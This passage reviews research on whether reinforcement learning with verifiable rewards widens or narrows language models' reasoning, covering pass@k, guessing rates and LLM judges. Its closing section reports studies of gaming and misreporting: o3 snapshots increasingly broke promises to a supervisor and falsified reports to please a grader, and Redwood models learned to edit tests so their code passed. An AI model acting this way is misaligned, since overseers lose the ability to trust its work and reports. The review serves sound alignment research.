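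The pattern also developed within a single run. As training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, its pass@256 steadily fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of questions it can solve. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's closed only part of the gap between the two models.

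They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. This is weaker evidence, because they used only two AIME problems and the measure, perplexity, averages over all tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity by only about 0.9%.

Pass@k also counts guesses, and these accumulate over many attempts. At a guess rate of 5%, a model that cannot solve a question still gets credit for it within 64 attempts with probability

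$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.962.$$

| Guess rate | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 47.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 64.1% |

Counting correct guesses can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a trained model always solves 60 of 100 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. On each attempt, the base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 questions and a 5% chance of guessing the answer to each of the other 50. The trained model leads 60% to 17.5% on the first attempt, but the base model leads 98% to 60% when each model gets 64 attempts. If only sound solutions count, the trained model still leads 60 to 50 after 64 attempts.

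Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem, so they read the reasoning on questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The table shows how many of these questions had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning.

| Questions | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

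These checks show that base models can solve some very hard questions by sound reasoning. They don't show how much guessing contributed to the 9-point lead on Minerva, because the researchers report no such check for that benchmark. The programming results are better evidence that guessing can't explain the whole pattern. Base models also caught up there, including on benchmarks with extended test sets, which a program is very unlikely to pass by chance.

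### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues responded with a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained using the DAPO recipe. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct. The difference was less clear on easier benchmarks, where the base model already finds sound solutions within a few attempts.

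People can't check that many solutions by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. Its mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as lucky guesses do. The panel of judges that Ren and colleagues tested missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. If a judge approves 39% of chance-correct answers and the guess rate is 0.1%, a model that cannot solve a question still gets credit within 1,024 attempts 33% of the time, about half as often as without a judge.

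Such misses can't easily explain Wen and colleagues' result, however, because they mostly help the model that guesses more. A judge's preference for the trained model's style could explain it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model learned to score well with a judge of reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain disappeared when its responses were rephrased. A judge that similarly rejects sound but untidy work will underrate base models, whose work is often untidy.

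Asking for more verdicts adds limited information. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that nine leading judge models provide only about as much information as two independent ones, because they make the same mistakes. Repeated verdicts from one model should share even more mistakes.

High agreement with the answer checker doesn't prove that a judge of reasoning is reliable either. *Cliff* (2026) trains models with rewards from a teacher model that judges their reasoning. The teacher and the answer checker agreed on 85% to 90% of responses, though agreement was lower with a teacher from Google's Gemma family. But a good judge should disagree with the checker whenever a right answer rests on bad reasoning, so the agreement rate can't be used to distinguish a good judge from one that only looks at the answer. Settling the dispute would require a large sample of solutions from both models,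 graded by experts who don't know which model wrote them.

### Beyond the base model

No judge is needed when a task's answers are nearly impossible to guess. Egashira and colleagues used such a task, adding decimals, and training with correct rewards produced different results in the two models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B, untrained, temperature 1 | 16.2% | 51.1% | 75.8% |
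| OLMo3-7B, untrained, temperature 0.6 | 28.3% | 65.0% | 81.0% |
| OLMo3-7B, trained | 93.5% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained, temperature 1 | 20.6% | 60.6% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained, temperature 0.6 | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 85.6% | 89.3% | 91.0% |

The trained OLMo model solved more problems in one attempt than the untrained one did in 16, though the untrained model's score was still rising and might catch up with more attempts. The untrained Qwen model did overtake its trained version by the sixteenth attempt when sampled at the lower temperature. Lowering the temperature, without any training, also produced half of Qwen's gain on the first attempt.

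Zhu and Kang found a clearer advantage for training on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on correct labels beat the base model at every number of attempts they tested. When trained on wrong labels, it beat the base model only with a single attempt and fell up to 6.1 points behind with more. In this experiment, accurate rewards therefore widened the range of questions that the model answered correctly at least once, while wrong rewards narrowed it. These counts still include guesses, and the result conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found in the same model with a different training recipe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base model, in this case by using a curriculum, a planned order of training questions.

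Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a solution that the base model can produce in principle may be out of reach in practice. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It solves the problem in about 0.5% of its attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model solves it in 61% of attempts. With 200 steps, the base model would need more than a billion attempts on average, and the trained model about seven. Only the trained model can solve that longer problem in practice, even though the base model could already do each step.

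### Serving the grader

Accurate rewards don't show why a model gives the right answer. When the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards the right thing, a model that tries to do what the user wants earns the same reward as one that tries to get a high score from the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

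Researchers generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how a model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more than the second does, the grader's supposed preferences influence the model more than the leadership's.

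Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
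|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result, as did tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots more often chose what the grader favored, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. This makes it less likely that the later snapshots had simply become better at learning from documents.

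However, the trend comes from a single run and was weak or mixed on some of the tests. The study also can't show that accurate rewards caused the trend, because it had no comparison run with more or less accurate graders.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two other models with RLVR on programming tasks where they could edit the tests, and they had learned to do so. When choosing a coding style, one of them shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. The other shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 before. Rewards that a model can cheat may therefore strengthen the tendency to serve the grader. But there was no comparison model trained on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit, so the increase could also come from reinforcement learning itself.
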